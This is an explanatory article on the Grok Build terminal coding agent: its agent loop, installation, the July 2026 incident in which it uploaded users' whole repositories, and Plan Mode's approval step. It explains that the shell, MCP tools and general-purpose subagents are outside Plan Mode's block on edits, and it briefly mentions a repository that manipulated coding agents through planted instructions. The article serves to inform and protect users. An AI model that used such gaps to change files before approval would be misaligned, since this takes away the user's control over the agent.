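# Grok Build's agent design: Plan Mode, parallel subagents and git worktrees

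## What is Grok Build, and which products have carried the name?

Grok Build is a coding agent for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a programming task. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released Grok Build in early beta on 14 May 2026 as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The company has since changed its name twice, and is now SpaceXSI. It has also acquired the code editor Cursor. On 30 November 2026 it renamed the editor Grok Build and moved the terminal tool onto Cursor's underlying software. Most of the detailed documentation of the terminal tool predates that move.

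### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more but still charges for delivery when an order comes to exactly $50. A programmer opens Grok Build in the folder with the shop's code and types that orders of exactly $50 should ship free.

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open that folder itself. A second piece of software, the harness, gives the model tools, carries out its requests and enforces limits. The harness first sends the model the programmer's sentence, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, in this case to search the folder for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and sends back the matching lines. The model requests the file that looks most promising, and the harness sends its text. One line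 waives the charge if the total is greater than 50. The model's next tool call is to replace "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and the harness changes the file, after asking the programmer for consent if the settings require it. The model then asks the harness to run the shop's automatic tests. If a test fails, the harness sends back the failure message and the model tries another edit. When the tests pass, the model describes the change in two sentences without making a tool call, which ends the loop.

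In Grok Build's source code, public since July, Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found tools for searching text, reading files, editing files and running commands, all ported from OpenCode, another coding agent. Willison was unsure when the harness switches to these copies. SpaceXAI's *xai-org/grok-build* describes the program as a "coding agent harness and TUI". TUI stands for terminal user interface, the full-screen text display in which a person uses Grok Build. The model is separate from both the harness and the display, so a user can swap it without changing either.

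The harness also controls the order of steps within a run, even when another program supplies the task. TanStack, which makes tools for web developers, offers an adapter that lets other programs start Grok Build, and TanStack's *Grok Build* lists "The harness owns the agent loop" among the limitations.

The model keeps no memory from one reply to the next, so at each step it must be given the conversation so far: the request, the files it has read, the output of the commands and its own earlier replies. All of this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, which varies by model. *Meet Grok Build 0.1 The Model That Codes Like an Agent*, by AI/ML API, a company that sells access to models, gives 256,000 tokens for one of xAI's coding models. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is roughly 190,000 English words. *Grok Build*, a page of personal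 notes by dsebastien from the time of the launch, gives 2 million tokens for the tool when it ran on a beta of Grok 4.3.

Badly designed tools can waste that space. According to Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's change notes, some add-on tools had been sending every result to the model twice. Version 1.0.72, released on 27 October, fixed this and cut the context each call used by about half. The delivery bug would never come near the limit, but a search through forty large files might, because the text of all forty stays in the conversation while the model works on the last one.

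Most programmers keep their code in git, a program that records a project's history, and much of Grok Build's design relies on it. A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. A commit is one saved snapshot in that history. A branch is a named line of commits, so the programmer can fix the delivery charge on one branch while the shop keeps running from another. A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes; for the delivery bug, it would show one line removed and one added. Merging brings the commits of one branch into another. If both branches have changed the same lines, git stops and leaves the choice between them to the user.

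Three features in xAI's launch material build on this loop. Plan Mode makes the agent write a plan first and blocks its edit tools from changing any other file until the user approves the plan. Subagents are child sessions, each with its own context window, that do parts of a task and return summaries to the parent session. Git worktrees are additional working directories attached to the same repository, which let several agents edit at the same time without overwriting one another's files. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* demonstrates subagents on a system whose slowest responses have become slower. Six subagents explore different areas of the code at once, including the checkout flow, the order services and the pricing engine. The demonstration doesn't include a comparison with a single agent on the same problem.

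### Releases, prices and access

At first, only SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could use the tool. According to dsebastien, that plan cost $99 a month as an introductory offer and $299 normally. xAI later opened the beta to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers. It edited the original launch announcement to include the wider access, but kept the words "Today we're launching" and gave no date for either the launch or the expansion.

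By autumn Grok Build had a free tier. Brethof AI's *Grok Build review*, a hands-on test of version 1.0.52 with facts checked on 15 October, found that Grok Build's maker described free use only as "Limited". Paid use drew on a weekly allowance that coding shared with chat, images and video, and the maker published no figure for it. A subscriber who makes a lot of video therefore has less left for code, and cannot work out beforehand how much. The reviewers also found that the tool needs no account, and they ran it on models served by Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. On 13 October, AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) listed a report of a single X subscription that combines Grok, Cursor and X Premium.

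The company published the source code under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July, a day after users protested that the tool had been uploading their files. Version 1.0.0 followed on 7 August. The changes reported in eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* (2026) were modest. Permission requests now showed the complete script that the agent wanted to run. The tool now started properly inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, when the project folder was large. Resuming a remote session now restored only the conversation, unless the user added an option to restore the code as well.

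Grok Build changes so often that a description of its behavior is of little use without a version or a date. Because of that last change, for example, anyone who followed July's instructions for resuming a session could get a different result in August from a command with the same name. The pace of updates did not slow afterwards. Releasebot had collected 161 updates by 11 November. The latest was version 1.0.77, dated 5 November, so the last part of the version number had risen from 0 to 77 in 90 days.

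### Three company names and the purchase of Cursor

The maker's name can also help date a document. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reports that xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and took the name SpaceXAI in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was already using that name on 8 July, in a report on the model Grok 4.5. By mid-October, Brethof AI was calling the company SpaceXSI. But the public code is still under "xai-org", and a news report of 3 December called Grok Build an xAI tool.

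Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a graphical code editor with built-in AI agents. Its partnership with Musk's company began in April 2026, according to Moon. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* that SpaceX announced the purchase on 16 June. Grok 4.5 was the first Grok model that Musk's company trained with Cursor, and it became Grok Build's default, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. So for a few months, one corporate family supplied the same model to two competing coding tools.

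SpaceX completed the purchase of Cursor on 14 August. The deal was an exchange of shares, and the parties valued Cursor at 60 billion dollars to set the ratio, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) from a SpaceX filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing also reports 608 million dollars of revenue from Cursor between the closing and the end of September. Cursor said it joined SpaceX for computing power. In Sunil (2026), *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, it cites access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the chance to build stronger models that cost less to run. Cursor's staff had some warning of the name change. Some days before the closing, PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that employees had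 heard the name would probably be dropped.

The purchase also put part of Cursor's appeal at risk, because it offered models from several companies, some of which were now competitors. OpenAI said in August that it would cut Cursor off from its models on 12 November. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and the market research firm IDC (2026) considered access to SpaceX's computing power a plausible reason. According to AlternativeTo, OpenAI's models remained available after the deadline, with no new end date. On 2 December the terminal tool added two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* notes that using them requires a Premium, Teams or Enterprise plan. Neither report suggests that the supply is secure in the long run.

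### Four things called Grok Build

Four products now go by some form of the name Grok Build. The first is the terminal tool, which SpaceXSI has begun to call Grok Build TUI. The second is the desktop app that used to be Cursor. The third is a mode in Grok's web and mobile apps that turns a written prompt into an app. The fourth is a language model, grok-build-0.1, which xAI put into public beta on 29 May. AI/ML API lists grok-code-fast-1 as one of the model's older names.

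Reports that seem to contradict each other often concern different products. AlternativeTo lists Grok Build as proprietary software, and Brethof AI praises it for being open source. Both are right, because AlternativeTo's entry describes the former Cursor editor and Brethof AI tested the terminal tool. The desktop app has also gained a feature called Apps, which publishes a finished project at a web address and is easy to confuse with the prompt-to-app mode. The Plan Mode, subagents and worktrees that xAI described in its launch announcement are features of the terminal tool.

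### The change of 30 November 2026

SpaceXSI announced the merger of the two product lines under the title "Cursor is now Grok Build". Cursor became the Grok Build desktop app, and the terminal tool became its companion product. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp gives a full account in *「Cursor」が「Grok Build」のデスクトップアプリに* (2026).

The main change on desktop is a rewritten Agents Window, where developers start and supervise agents. The new version moves heavy work to separate threads and no longer relies on the internals of VS Code, the Microsoft editor on which Cursor's editor is based. SpaceXSI designed it for dozens or hundreds of agents at a time and released it in open beta, with wider availability to follow over some weeks. The company claimed in its announcement that the window responds three times as fast as before, and promised three to ten times on the product's X account. It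 also says that a small team working with Grok Build's agents finished the rewrite in weeks, after expecting it to take months.

Several other features arrived with the window. Colleagues can share a project with each other and with their agents. Agents can check that an interface works by operating desktop programs on the user's machine or on a virtual machine in the cloud. They can also keep working over a remote connection after the user closes the laptop. A software kit lets developers build agents on the same harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the logo stays and that the editor, saved agent sessions and third-party models still work. Users who call the agent by typing @Cursor in Slack or GitHub must type @Build instead from 7 December.

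The terminal tool kept its interface but adopted an improved version of Cursor's agent harness, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits with making Cursor popular. Users can now directly choose Anthropic, Google and open models, and they can steer a laptop session from a phone. One command imports Claude Code's settings, including its permissions, and others resume unfinished Claude Code and Codex sessions. Scripts that start the tool with the command "agent" need no changes.

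GameBusiness.jp also lists three additions to how the agents work: a mode that splits a large job among hundreds of agents and checks the results, a memory that carries knowledge from one session to the next, and direct messages between subagents. At least two had forerunners. eWeek reports that workflows, which divide a job among many agents, had been on by default since 22 July, and the Releasebot notes for 2 November describe how messages between subagents appear on screen. Some of what the announcement presents as new may be Cursor's version of features the terminal tool already had.

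It is harder to tell how much of the older documentation still applies. The table compares dated accounts of the terminal tool under its original harness with what reports have confirmed since the switch.

| Behaviour | Account under the original harness | Reported under Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-screen terminal interface | 1.0.77, 5 November | Unchanged, according to GameBusiness.jp |
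| Subagents and large parallel jobs | 1.0.75, 4 November | Present, according to GameBusiness.jp and EconoTimes |
| Running from scripts | 1.0.74, 2 November | Present, according to EconoTimes |
| Asking for consent before commands | 1.0.74, 2 November | "Approval workflows" in EconoTimes, without detail |
| Plan Mode's block on edits | 1.0.52, in the test by Brethof AI | No confirmation in these reports |
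| Creating worktrees | 1.0.68, 22 October | No confirmation in these reports |

The gap in the last two rows matters because these features depend on the harness as well as the interface. The screen that shows a plan and waits for approval belongs to the interface, which SpaceXSI says is the same. But the harness enforces the rule that blocks the edit tools in the meantime. That rule could be stricter or looser than before behind the same screen, and the user would see no difference until an edit went through. Similarly, a familiar menu entry for worktrees does not show which files the new harness copies or where it puts them.

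The two features have probably survived in some form, since it would be odd for the company to drop what it advertised at launch. But their exact behaviour is documented only for the original harness, in release notes up to version 1.0.77 and in tests of earlier versions. It is safer to test Plan Mode on a copy of the project before relying on it to protect important files.

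## What does the one-command installation set up, and what data has it sent away?

One command installs Grok Build. On macOS and Linux, the command is `curl -fsSL ADDRESS | bash`, where ADDRESS is the location of a script named install.sh on the company's website. The program curl downloads the script, and the pipe (the vertical bar) passes it to bash, which runs it. On Windows, the equivalent PowerShell command is `irm ADDRESS | iex`, with a script named install.ps1. According to SpaceXAI's *Getting Started* guide, as of 29 November 2026, the command downloads the latest stable release and adds "grok" to the PATH, the list of folders where the terminal looks for programs. Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* adds that almost any computer can run it, because the AI processing happens in the cloud.

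The command mainly installs a binary, a program file that the computer runs directly. In July, the pseudonymous security researcher cereblab found it on a Mac in a hidden folder named .grok inside the home directory (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The same folder holds the user's settings, sign-in credentials and session history. Version 0.2.68 also came with a second binary, named "agent", and a user guide (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Build 0.2.68*, 2026).

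### What the pipe asks the user to trust

Bash runs whatever text it receives with the user's permissions. The install script could therefore read the user's files, change settings or install other programs, and the pipe starts it before the user has read any of it. The encrypted connection stops a stranger from altering the script in transit, but it doesn't help if someone has tampered with the company's server or if the company itself has put something unwelcome in the script.

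A cautious user can save the script to a file and read it before running it, but the script mainly downloads a binary, which is much harder to read. In July, code in the binary was uploading whole repositories, and cereblab found no mention of this in the install script or the quick-start instructions.

Users can also install the tool without the piped script. Companies that block the download site can use npm, a JavaScript package manager, with the command given in xAI's *Enterprise Deployments*, last updated on 10 August. Since July, users can also compile the program from its published source code, and only this method gives them a binary built from code that anyone can read.

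Users also have to keep trusting the company after installation. In version 0.2.68, the program checked for updates at every launch unless the user turned this off. It also accepted remote settings from the company, which applied wherever the user had not set something different. These settings let the company change how an installed copy behaved without sending a new version, as it did in July.

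### Signing in and starting in a project

The user opens the project's folder in the terminal and types "grok". On the first launch, a browser window opens for sign-in, and the tool saves the credentials and renews them automatically. On a remote machine with no browser, it can print a web address and a short code, which the user enters on another device. Scripts use an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying account, stored in a variable named XAI_API_KEY. Companies can also connect their own sign-in systems.

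According to xAI, Grok Build first uses any key the user has tied to a particular model, then the signed-in session, then XAI_API_KEY. This could surprise a programmer who has signed in through the browser and later sets that variable, because Grok Build will stay on the signed-in account.

The guide lists an account or an API key as a requirement. Brethof AI's reviewers used the tool without an account, so the requirement seems to apply only to Grok models.

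The guide suggests "Explain this repo" as a first prompt. Grok Build reads the files it needs, shows each step and answers with a summary, which confirms that the installation, sign-in and project all work. Typing @ before a file name directs the agent to that file. In the earlier online shop example, the programmer could name the file containing the delivery rule so the agent wouldn't have to search for it. Either way, Grok Build by default sends the text of every file it opens to the company's servers.

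### What it picks up from an existing project

Many projects already contain instructions and add-ons for other coding agents. xAI promised at launch that these would work "out of the box". The most common is AGENTS.md, a text file that tells agents about a project's conventions, such as that the shop stores prices in cents. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, which the user can call by name or the agent can load when a task seems to match. A hook is a script that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after a file edit. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a program that connects the agent to an outside service, such as the issue tracker Linear. A plugin bundles several of these into one installation. According to xAI's product page, users can install plugins from a marketplace or any git repository.

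Grok Build also reads part of the settings file that companies use to manage Claude Code on staff machines. It applies the permission rules, the list of approved MCP servers, the marketplace restrictions and a few settings for telemetry (usage data that a program sends to its maker). It does not apply any ban on skipping permission requests, so a company that relies on that ban must set it again for Grok Build.

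Automatic pickup saves work in one's own project but is riskier in someone else's. eWeek mentions research in which a harmless-looking GitHub repository manipulated coding agents that read its instructions and ran commands. According to the September version of the guide, `grok inspect` lists the instructions, skills, plugins, hooks and MCP servers the tool has found in the current folder. It makes sense to run it before the first prompt in an unfamiliar repository.

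### Which model ran it at launch

Accounts of the launch differ on which model Grok Build used. Both remio's article and dsebastien's notes name a beta of Grok 4.3. Other accounts name grok-code-fast-1 or grok-build-0.1.

Grok Build most likely ran on grok-build-0.1 from its launch on 14 May, though Grok 4.3 may have run it for the first few days. xAI's *Grok Build 0.1 on API* (2026), dated 29 May, calls grok-build-0.1 "the same model that powers the Grok Build CLI" (command-line interface, meaning the terminal tool). SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* name no model in the entry for 14 May and date early access to grok-build-0.1 to 19 May. The tool could still have launched on that model if subscribers could use it inside the tool some days before developers could call it directly.

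The evidence that grok-code-fast-1 ever ran the tool is much weaker, and the claim may come from a redirect. The company has retired that name and now sends requests that use it to grok-build-0.1, according to the directory entry *Grok Build 0.1*, which its publisher checked on 8 September. Anyone who looks up one name therefore finds the other, but this doesn't show that the older model ran the tool.

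The default model has changed several times since. In version 0.2.68, of 26 June, it was set to "grok-build", with no version number. Grok 4.5 became the default on 8 July, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), although users in the European Union had to wait. For developers who paid by use, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $1 and $2 for grok-build-0.1. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 7cfcb20d2b50* (2026) records the same default in the published code of 18 July, with three levels of reasoning effort. The September guide lists Grok 4.6 as the tool's model. By 29 November the guide was pointing developers to Grok 4.7, without stating that the tool itself ran on it.

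Users can also bring their own model by adding a few lines to `config.toml` that give the model's identifier, the address of the service that runs it and the name of the variable that holds the key. The address can belong to another company or to the user's own machine. Users can switch models during a session with the `/model` command.

This changes where the main model's requests go, but it may not redirect other requests. In version 0.2.68, for example, the web search tool had a separate model setting, which was set to an xAI model. A user who replaced only the main model would still have sent searches to xAI.

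### The published source code

SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents the 15 July release as a way for users to see exactly how the tool works. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, excluding blank lines and comments, and only about 3% appeared to be copied from other projects. The size surprised Willison, but it is not unusual for a terminal agent, since Codex has 950,933 lines by the same count.

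The repository's README lists separate folders for the terminal interface (including the screens for reviewing plans and diffs), the runtime for the agent loop, the tools, and the code that handles files, version control and checkpoints on the user's machine. The code for subagents, plugins, hooks and MCP servers is also public, as are the model's standing instructions. Willison noticed an oddity in those instructions, which forbid subagents, but not the main agent, from revealing them to the user.

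The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. According to the README, the company does not accept outside contributions, although CyberInsider reported that developers could contribute improvements. People who want a modified version therefore have to maintain their own copy. One commenter on cereblab's analysis soon advertised such a copy, "Gork Build", which supposedly sends no secrets to xAI. By 10 September, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed about 5,000 copies, though many people copy a repository without changing it.

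The release was hasty. Gergely reports in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the engineer Elliot Arledge tried to run the project's automatic tests and got more than 190 errors before any test could start. After Arledge repaired the setup, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed, some because they read the tester's real Claude Code settings. These problems suggest that nobody had tried the public version before the company published it, but they don't mean that the tool itself worked badly, since the company builds it with a different system internally.

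Willison found only one commit in the public repository, so its history does not show when or why the company added any feature. The company develops the tool in a private repository and occasionally copies the code to the public one. The public code can be older than the binary that the install command downloads, so reading it cannot fully verify what that binary does.

### The July uploads

The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* dates cereblab's analysis of Grok Build version 0.2.93 to Saturday 11 July. cereblab sent the tool's traffic through a program that decrypts and records it, and planted unique strings in the test files to see where their contents ended up.

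When the agent read a file of fake passwords, it sent the passwords to the company unredacted. All agents that use a cloud model have to send it the files it works on, but this tool also put a second copy of the passwords in an archive that it sent to storage.

In one test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the entire repository as a git bundle, a single file containing a project and its history. After intercepting the bundle, cereblab rebuilt the repository from it and recovered all four commits and a planted file that the agent had never opened. The same thing happened with a second, unrelated repository.

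When cereblab tested a repository of about 12 gigabytes of random files, 192 kilobytes went to the model and 5.10 gigabytes went to storage, and the upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording. The server accepted every storage request, even after the account had reached its limit for free use of the model. Turning off the setting "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads, because it only controlled whether the company could train on the data.

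These results are strong because cereblab published the captured files and the steps to repeat the test. cereblab also withdrew its earlier conclusion that the large uploads were failing, after finding that the first measurement had missed part of the traffic. The analysis does not show that the company trained on the code or that its staff read it, and cereblab did not test files that git is set to ignore. A git bundle contains only committed files, so it leaves out a password file that was never committed, but a password that someone committed and later deleted is still in the history.

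The Hacker News (2026) reports that cereblab ran a similar test on rival tools. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

Other users then checked their own machines. One of them, wetlink, had the same binary as cereblab and found 339 queued uploads from four repositories in its log. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. Another user, whom Willison quotes, reported seeing the tool upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers), a password manager's database and private photos. The evidence for these wider uploads is weaker. An entry in wetlink's log shows that the tool prepared an upload, not that it arrived, which is why cereblab had refused to count the queue as proof.

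On Monday 13 July the uploads stopped, although cereblab was still running the same binary. Six new tests produced no storage requests, and the server was now sending a setting that disabled code uploads. The developer Peter Dedene received the same setting on another account. The company replied on X that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, under which it stores nothing after answering a request. Everyone else could type `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete earlier data. Cereblab tested that command and found that it changed only what the company kept, and that the tool still sent the data.

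Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Musk promised the same day that all data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". Musk wrote in another post that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely objected that a project's history and its password files don't help with that. Musk's remark is the closest the company came to an explanation, and it doesn't explain uploading whole repositories by default.

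Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* reproduces a fuller statement that the company released with the source code on 15 July. The company acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default from all users without zero data retention, and said it had turned this default off for everyone on 12 July. The company is the only source for that date. The date is consistent with cereblab's observation that uploads ended on 13 July, because retention and uploading had separate settings.

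The company also claimed that all users had always been able to disable uploads in the tool. The claim has some support, since wetlink found a line for the settings file that blocked whole-repository uploads in version 0.2.93, even when other settings were meant to force them on. But people who did not know about the uploads had no reason to look for that line, and the obvious privacy setting had no effect on the uploads.

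The promised deletion is harder to assess. The 15 July statement refers to "all retained data deleted" and, a few sentences later, to data that "we are deleting". Noqta's *xAI's Grok Build Caught Silently Uploading Entire Code Repositories to the Cloud* (2026) reports that one user opted out through `/privacy` and found all 143 archives from their machine still in storage more than a day later. This is a single second-hand report, and the company may have removed the archives afterwards. By 9 August the company had said the deletion was complete, but eWeek knew of no public, independent audit. The published code cannot show whether the archives were deleted, because it runs on users' machines and the archives were on the company's servers.

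A separate analysis of version 0.2.99, cited by The Hacker News, found that the upload code was still in the binary, disabled only by a setting on the server. The company could have turned uploads on again without an update. In the source published on 15 July, Willison found that parts of the upload code remained, but the function for uploading session archives now only returned an error. The company would have to release a new version to reverse that. This is a better safeguard, though not a very strong one for people whose copy updates automatically.

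The company has not disclosed how many people the uploads affected, how long it kept the data or whether anyone looked at it. Axios and The Hacker News advise users from that period to replace any passwords, keys or other credentials the tool could have sent, because deleting a copy does not undo the exposure.

Ordinary use still sends prompts and file contents to the company, unless the user has set up another model. The August documentation also lists a server for syncing sessions remotely, and an organization that blocks it keeps its sessions on its own machines. All of this describes the original harness, but the tool now runs on Cursor's. To find out what it sends now, a user would have to record its traffic again, as cereblab did in July.

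## How does Plan Mode work, and what does it block?

Plan Mode suits tasks where a wrong start would waste a lot of work. It blocks only the agent's edit tools, and looser rules apply to the others, including the one that runs commands. xAI's *Modes and Commands*, the newest documentation of the feature, dates from 9 November, three weeks before the terminal tool moved to Cursor's harness.

### From the request to the first edit

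xAI's own example is a login system. Many websites keep people logged in with sessions: the server stores a record for each visitor, and the browser sends a cookie that identifies the record. A JSON Web Token (JWT) does the same job without the record. It is a signed piece of text that states who the visitor is, so the server only has to check the signature. Such tokens usually expire quickly, and the browser gets new ones by presenting a longer-lived refresh token. With rotation, each use of the refresh token also replaces it, which limits what a thief can do with an old copy.

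In xAI's *Plan and implement code changes*, a programmer asks Grok Build to move from sessions to JWTs with rotation and to keep the old system working during the changeover. The programmer doesn't specify how long the two systems should run side by side or which part of the code should change first.

The agent first looks at how the existing login code is organized and searches for everything that depends on sessions. If something is still unclear, it can ask the user multiple-choice questions. In the website design demonstration on xAI's product page, the first of three questions offers three styles and a field for the user's own answer. The answers go into the plan. For the login system, a sensible question would be how long old sessions should stay valid, since changing the answer later could mean rewriting code.

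Next the agent writes the plan to a file named plan.md. The product page also shows a sample for the login example, and it is very short. Under "Bottom Line", the agent proposes to replace sessions with rotating tokens behind a flag (a switch that turns the new code on or off), with seven days of compatibility. Under "Approach" there are three steps:

- add a function that verifies tokens, in the file src/lib/jwt.ts
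- add an address, /auth/refresh, where browsers exchange refresh tokens
- replace the session check in authMiddleware, code that handles requests before the rest of the application does

A careful reviewer could object that the plan includes no tests and doesn't explain how logging out will work once the server keeps no record to delete, or why seven days is the right period. xAI promises plans with "file-level specifics", but this one gives the path of only one file. It is a demonstration on a sales page, so real plans may well be longer. Still, it suggests that a user may be approving only a few lines about what the model intends to do, from which it will have to work out all the code.

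When the agent finishes the plan, the terminal interface opens it on a review screen. In xAI's walkthrough, the programmer asks the agent to put the middleware first, so that both login methods can run at the same time during the migration. The programmer also asks it to drop PKCE, an extra protection for apps that cannot store a secret securely, because all of the company's client programs can. The second request is a good argument for planning because it depends on a fact about the clients that may not appear in the code.

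The programmer then approves the plan and tells the agent to run the tests after each step and report anything that breaks. The agent edits the project's code only after this approval. In the walkthrough, it splits the work among subagents, with one writing the middleware, another updating the refresh tokens and a third running the tests.

### Ways into Plan Mode, and when to use it

The command `/plan` turns on Plan Mode for the next prompt. If the user adds a task description after the command, the agent starts planning at once. Shift+Tab cycles through the modes, and one press from the normal mode reaches Plan. According to xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026), last updated on 21 July, the agent can also enter the mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, and this does not count as a permission request. But an early user, Greyling, wrote in *Grok Build CLI* that the agent proposes entering the mode.

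A user can also start a session in Plan Mode by launching the tool with `--permission-mode plan`. xAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that before version 1.0.65, which Releasebot dates to 20 October, this option started the session in the default mode, contrary to the documentation. Anyone who used the option before then worked without the block on edits, and the only sign would have been the absence of the word "plan" from the status display.

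Plan Mode doesn't work well in headless mode, where a script runs the agent and nobody is there to approve anything. When TanStack's adapter runs the tool with automatic approval, it adds the `--no-plan` option so that the run doesn't get stuck.

xAI recommends planning when the architecture is ambiguous, the requirements are unclear or a restructuring would have a large impact. It advises against it for obvious bug fixes, renames, formatting and other changes with one clear path. For pure research, it suggests simply letting the agent explore. By this advice, the delivery bug described earlier needs no plan, because the user can check the one-line fix faster than they could read a plan for it.

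The advice is sensible, but it works only if the user can tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand. Renaming a database field, for example, can look trivial even when another company's program reads that field. The agent can start planning by itself, which may help in such cases, but xAI gives no figures on how often the agent recognizes them.

### The review screen

The review screen shows the plan with a prompt where the user can type. These are its keys, as of 21 July:

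| Key | Effect |
|---|---|
| a | Approve the plan and start the work, with any pending comments |
| s | Request changes by typing notes and pressing Enter |
| c | Comment on the selected line or range of lines |
| q | Quit the plan and turn Plan Mode off |
| Tab | Move between the plan and the prompt |

At launch, xAI said users could also rewrite the plan entirely. The list of keys doesn't include a separate key for this, so users presumably press "s" to ask for a rewrite.

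After a request for changes, the agent revises the plan while edits stay blocked. If the user instead adds comments and presses "a" to approve, the agent receives the comments with the approval and seems to start work immediately. xAI notes that since version 1.0.51 the tool keeps comments made during a revision and sends them when the user approves. Approving with comments is fine for a remark such as "call this function verifyToken", but if a comment changes the design, it's safer to request changes and read the new version.

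A user who presses "q" to reject a plan may not realize that quitting also lifts the block on edits. If the session was in always-approve mode before planning, that setting comes back, and the agent can act on the next prompt without asking. A user who wants to keep discussing the plan can request changes instead, because xAI says Plan Mode stays on until the user approves or quits.

The single-letter shortcuts for reviewing a plan could approve it by accident. Before version 1.0.72, released on 27 October, a review note that started with the letter "a" approved the plan, so a programmer who began to type "add a test for logging out" could have started the work they were trying to correct. Version 1.0.63 had fixed a similar bug. If a review screen opened while the user was typing something else, the next letter could trigger one of its shortcuts, including approval. The tool now keeps the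 typed text as a review note. These were small interface bugs, but they could defeat the purpose of Plan Mode because a single keypress is enough to move from planning to editing.

Other changes in the autumn made the review harder to miss. Since version 1.0.85, the tool sends the same terminal notification for a plan as for a permission request. Since 1.0.88, a simplified display called minimal mode shows a message when the tool rejects a request to revise the plan, whereas previously the review stayed stuck.

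The review screen opens even if the plan is empty, so the agent cannot skip approval by writing nothing. The command `/view-plan` reopens a saved plan.

### What the harness blocks

Until the user approves the plan, the harness rejects all calls to the edit tools except edits to the plan file. This applies in every permission mode, the setting that decides which tool calls need the user's consent. Even in always-approve mode, trying to edit another file returns only a short error message, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.98* (2026). The review screen also still appears in auto and always-approve modes.

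The harness enforces this rule, so it holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions. Not every plan mode works this way. Ronacher (2025) found that another coding agent's edit tool remained available in plan mode, and that the prompt was the main thing keeping the model from using it. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only.

But Grok Build's rule covers only the edit tools of the session that is doing the planning. This is how xAI described the rest on 21 July:

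| Action before approval | Rule |
|---|---|
| Editing the plan file | Allowed |
| Editing any other file with an edit tool | Rejected in every permission mode |
| Reading files | Follows the permission mode |
| Running shell commands | Follows the permission mode; commands can still write to files |
| Using MCP tools | Follows the permission mode |
| Edits by subagents | Outside the parent's block; subagents inherit the permission mode |

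The most important exception is the shell. xAI states that "Plan mode gates edit tools, not the shell". In the default permission mode, ask, a shell command that the user hasn't already allowed waits for consent. xAI's *Permissions* (2026) explains that in always-approve mode, the command runs unless a deny rule or a hook prevents it. Users who have turned off permission requests therefore have the least protection during planning, and they may be the most likely to think of Plan Mode as their safeguard.

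There is a reasonable case for leaving the shell available, though xAI doesn't make it. An agent planning a login migration might need to run the existing tests or look through the project's history, which usually requires shell commands. Without the shell, its plans would be worse. The harness could block only harmful commands, but it would have to recognize them reliably, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a command will write anything. Even a test run often creates temporary files.

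MCP tools raise a different problem because they can act outside the project. An agent connected to an issue tracker, for example, might be able to create or close issues without changing any code. Plan Mode again leaves it to the permission mode to allow or block these calls.

Some subagents can get around Plan Mode's block, depending on their type. xAI's *Subagents* (2026) lists three built-in types. The two meant for exploring and planning have no shell and cannot edit, so a planning agent can start explorers, as in xAI's demonstrations, without bypassing the block. A general-purpose subagent can bypass it because it has full capabilities. Custom types may also be able to, depending on the tools the user has given them.

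Plan Mode only stops the agent from rewriting files through its edit tools before anyone has agreed on what it should build. A user who needs to be sure that nothing changes before approval has to rely on the permission mode or the sandbox.

### How xAI's description changed from May to July

None of these limits were clear at launch. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Grok Build CLI Beta* noted that xAI hadn't disclosed whether the approval step covered every kind of operation or only file writes. It said company adoption would depend on this detail, and warned that a tool that controlled file writes but not shell commands would give teams "a false sense of control".

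Around the same time, Greyling wrote that an agent in Plan Mode could neither edit files nor run destructive commands. The July documentation doesn't support the claim about destructive commands. Greyling may have been using the default permission mode, in which a destructive command would normally have triggered a consent prompt, and mistaken that prompt for part of Plan Mode. The tool may also have behaved differently in May.

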